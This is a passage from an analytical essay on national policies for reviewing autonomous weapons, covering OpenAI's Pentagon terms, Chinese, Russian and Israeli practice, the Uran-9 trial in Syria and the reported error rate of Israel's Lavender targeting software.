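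OpenAI accepted different terms, which bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that later changes to the rules would not loosen this limit. But the 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human decision on each attack, so the limit may rule out less than it seems to. The Pentagon's own reviewers would still mostly decide whether to hold back an unreliable weapon.

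### Chinese, Russian and Israeli policy

China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to review new weapons. The United States and Israel are not parties, yet the United States has published far more about its review process than China or Russia has. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the quality of a country's reviews from its legal duty to hold them.

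China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A weapon meets its very narrow definition of unacceptable only if it operates without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn in ways its makers did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A Harpy falls outside the definition, and so would the patrol boats if their owner could recall them. As with Meier's exclusion of Patriot and Aegis, a state can keep a promise like this without giving up any weapon it plans to buy.

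Chinese officers seem to worry about reliability. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in a 2024 study and found many experts who doubted that military AI was trustworthy enough or that China could test it properly. This fits Meier's view that professional soldiers distrust erratic machines. But the articles express opinions, and China has released no documents that show whether these doubts have led it to hold back a weapon.

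Russia adopted one weapon after a poor trial. In 2018 it sent the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon, to Syria. A Russian military researcher later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The army formally adopted it early the next year, though engineers may have corrected some of the faults by then. The Uran-9 was not autonomous. It has apparently seen little use in Ukraine, perhaps because here too commanders were harder to satisfy than officials.

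Israel opposes a new treaty and says existing law is sufficient. How much control it leaves to people has varied with the task. It was early to build the Harpy, but the later Harop keeps an operator who watches the video and can call off the dive. Soldiers in a control room fire the machine guns it installed along the Gaza fence. In 2007, Israeli officers told Defense News that they hoped to let these guns fire by themselves one day but wanted to keep a person involved at first. There is no public sign that Israel has since removed the person.

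In Gaza, the Israeli army also used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that officers had checked a sample, found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases and approved it anyway. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

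If the report is right, a professional army with its own legal advisers measured how often Lavender was wrong, could not tell which people it was wrong about, and decided the error rate was acceptable in wartime. Lavender is not a weapon, and people ordered the strikes, but reviewers who required only a known error rate would approve an autonomous weapon on the same basis.
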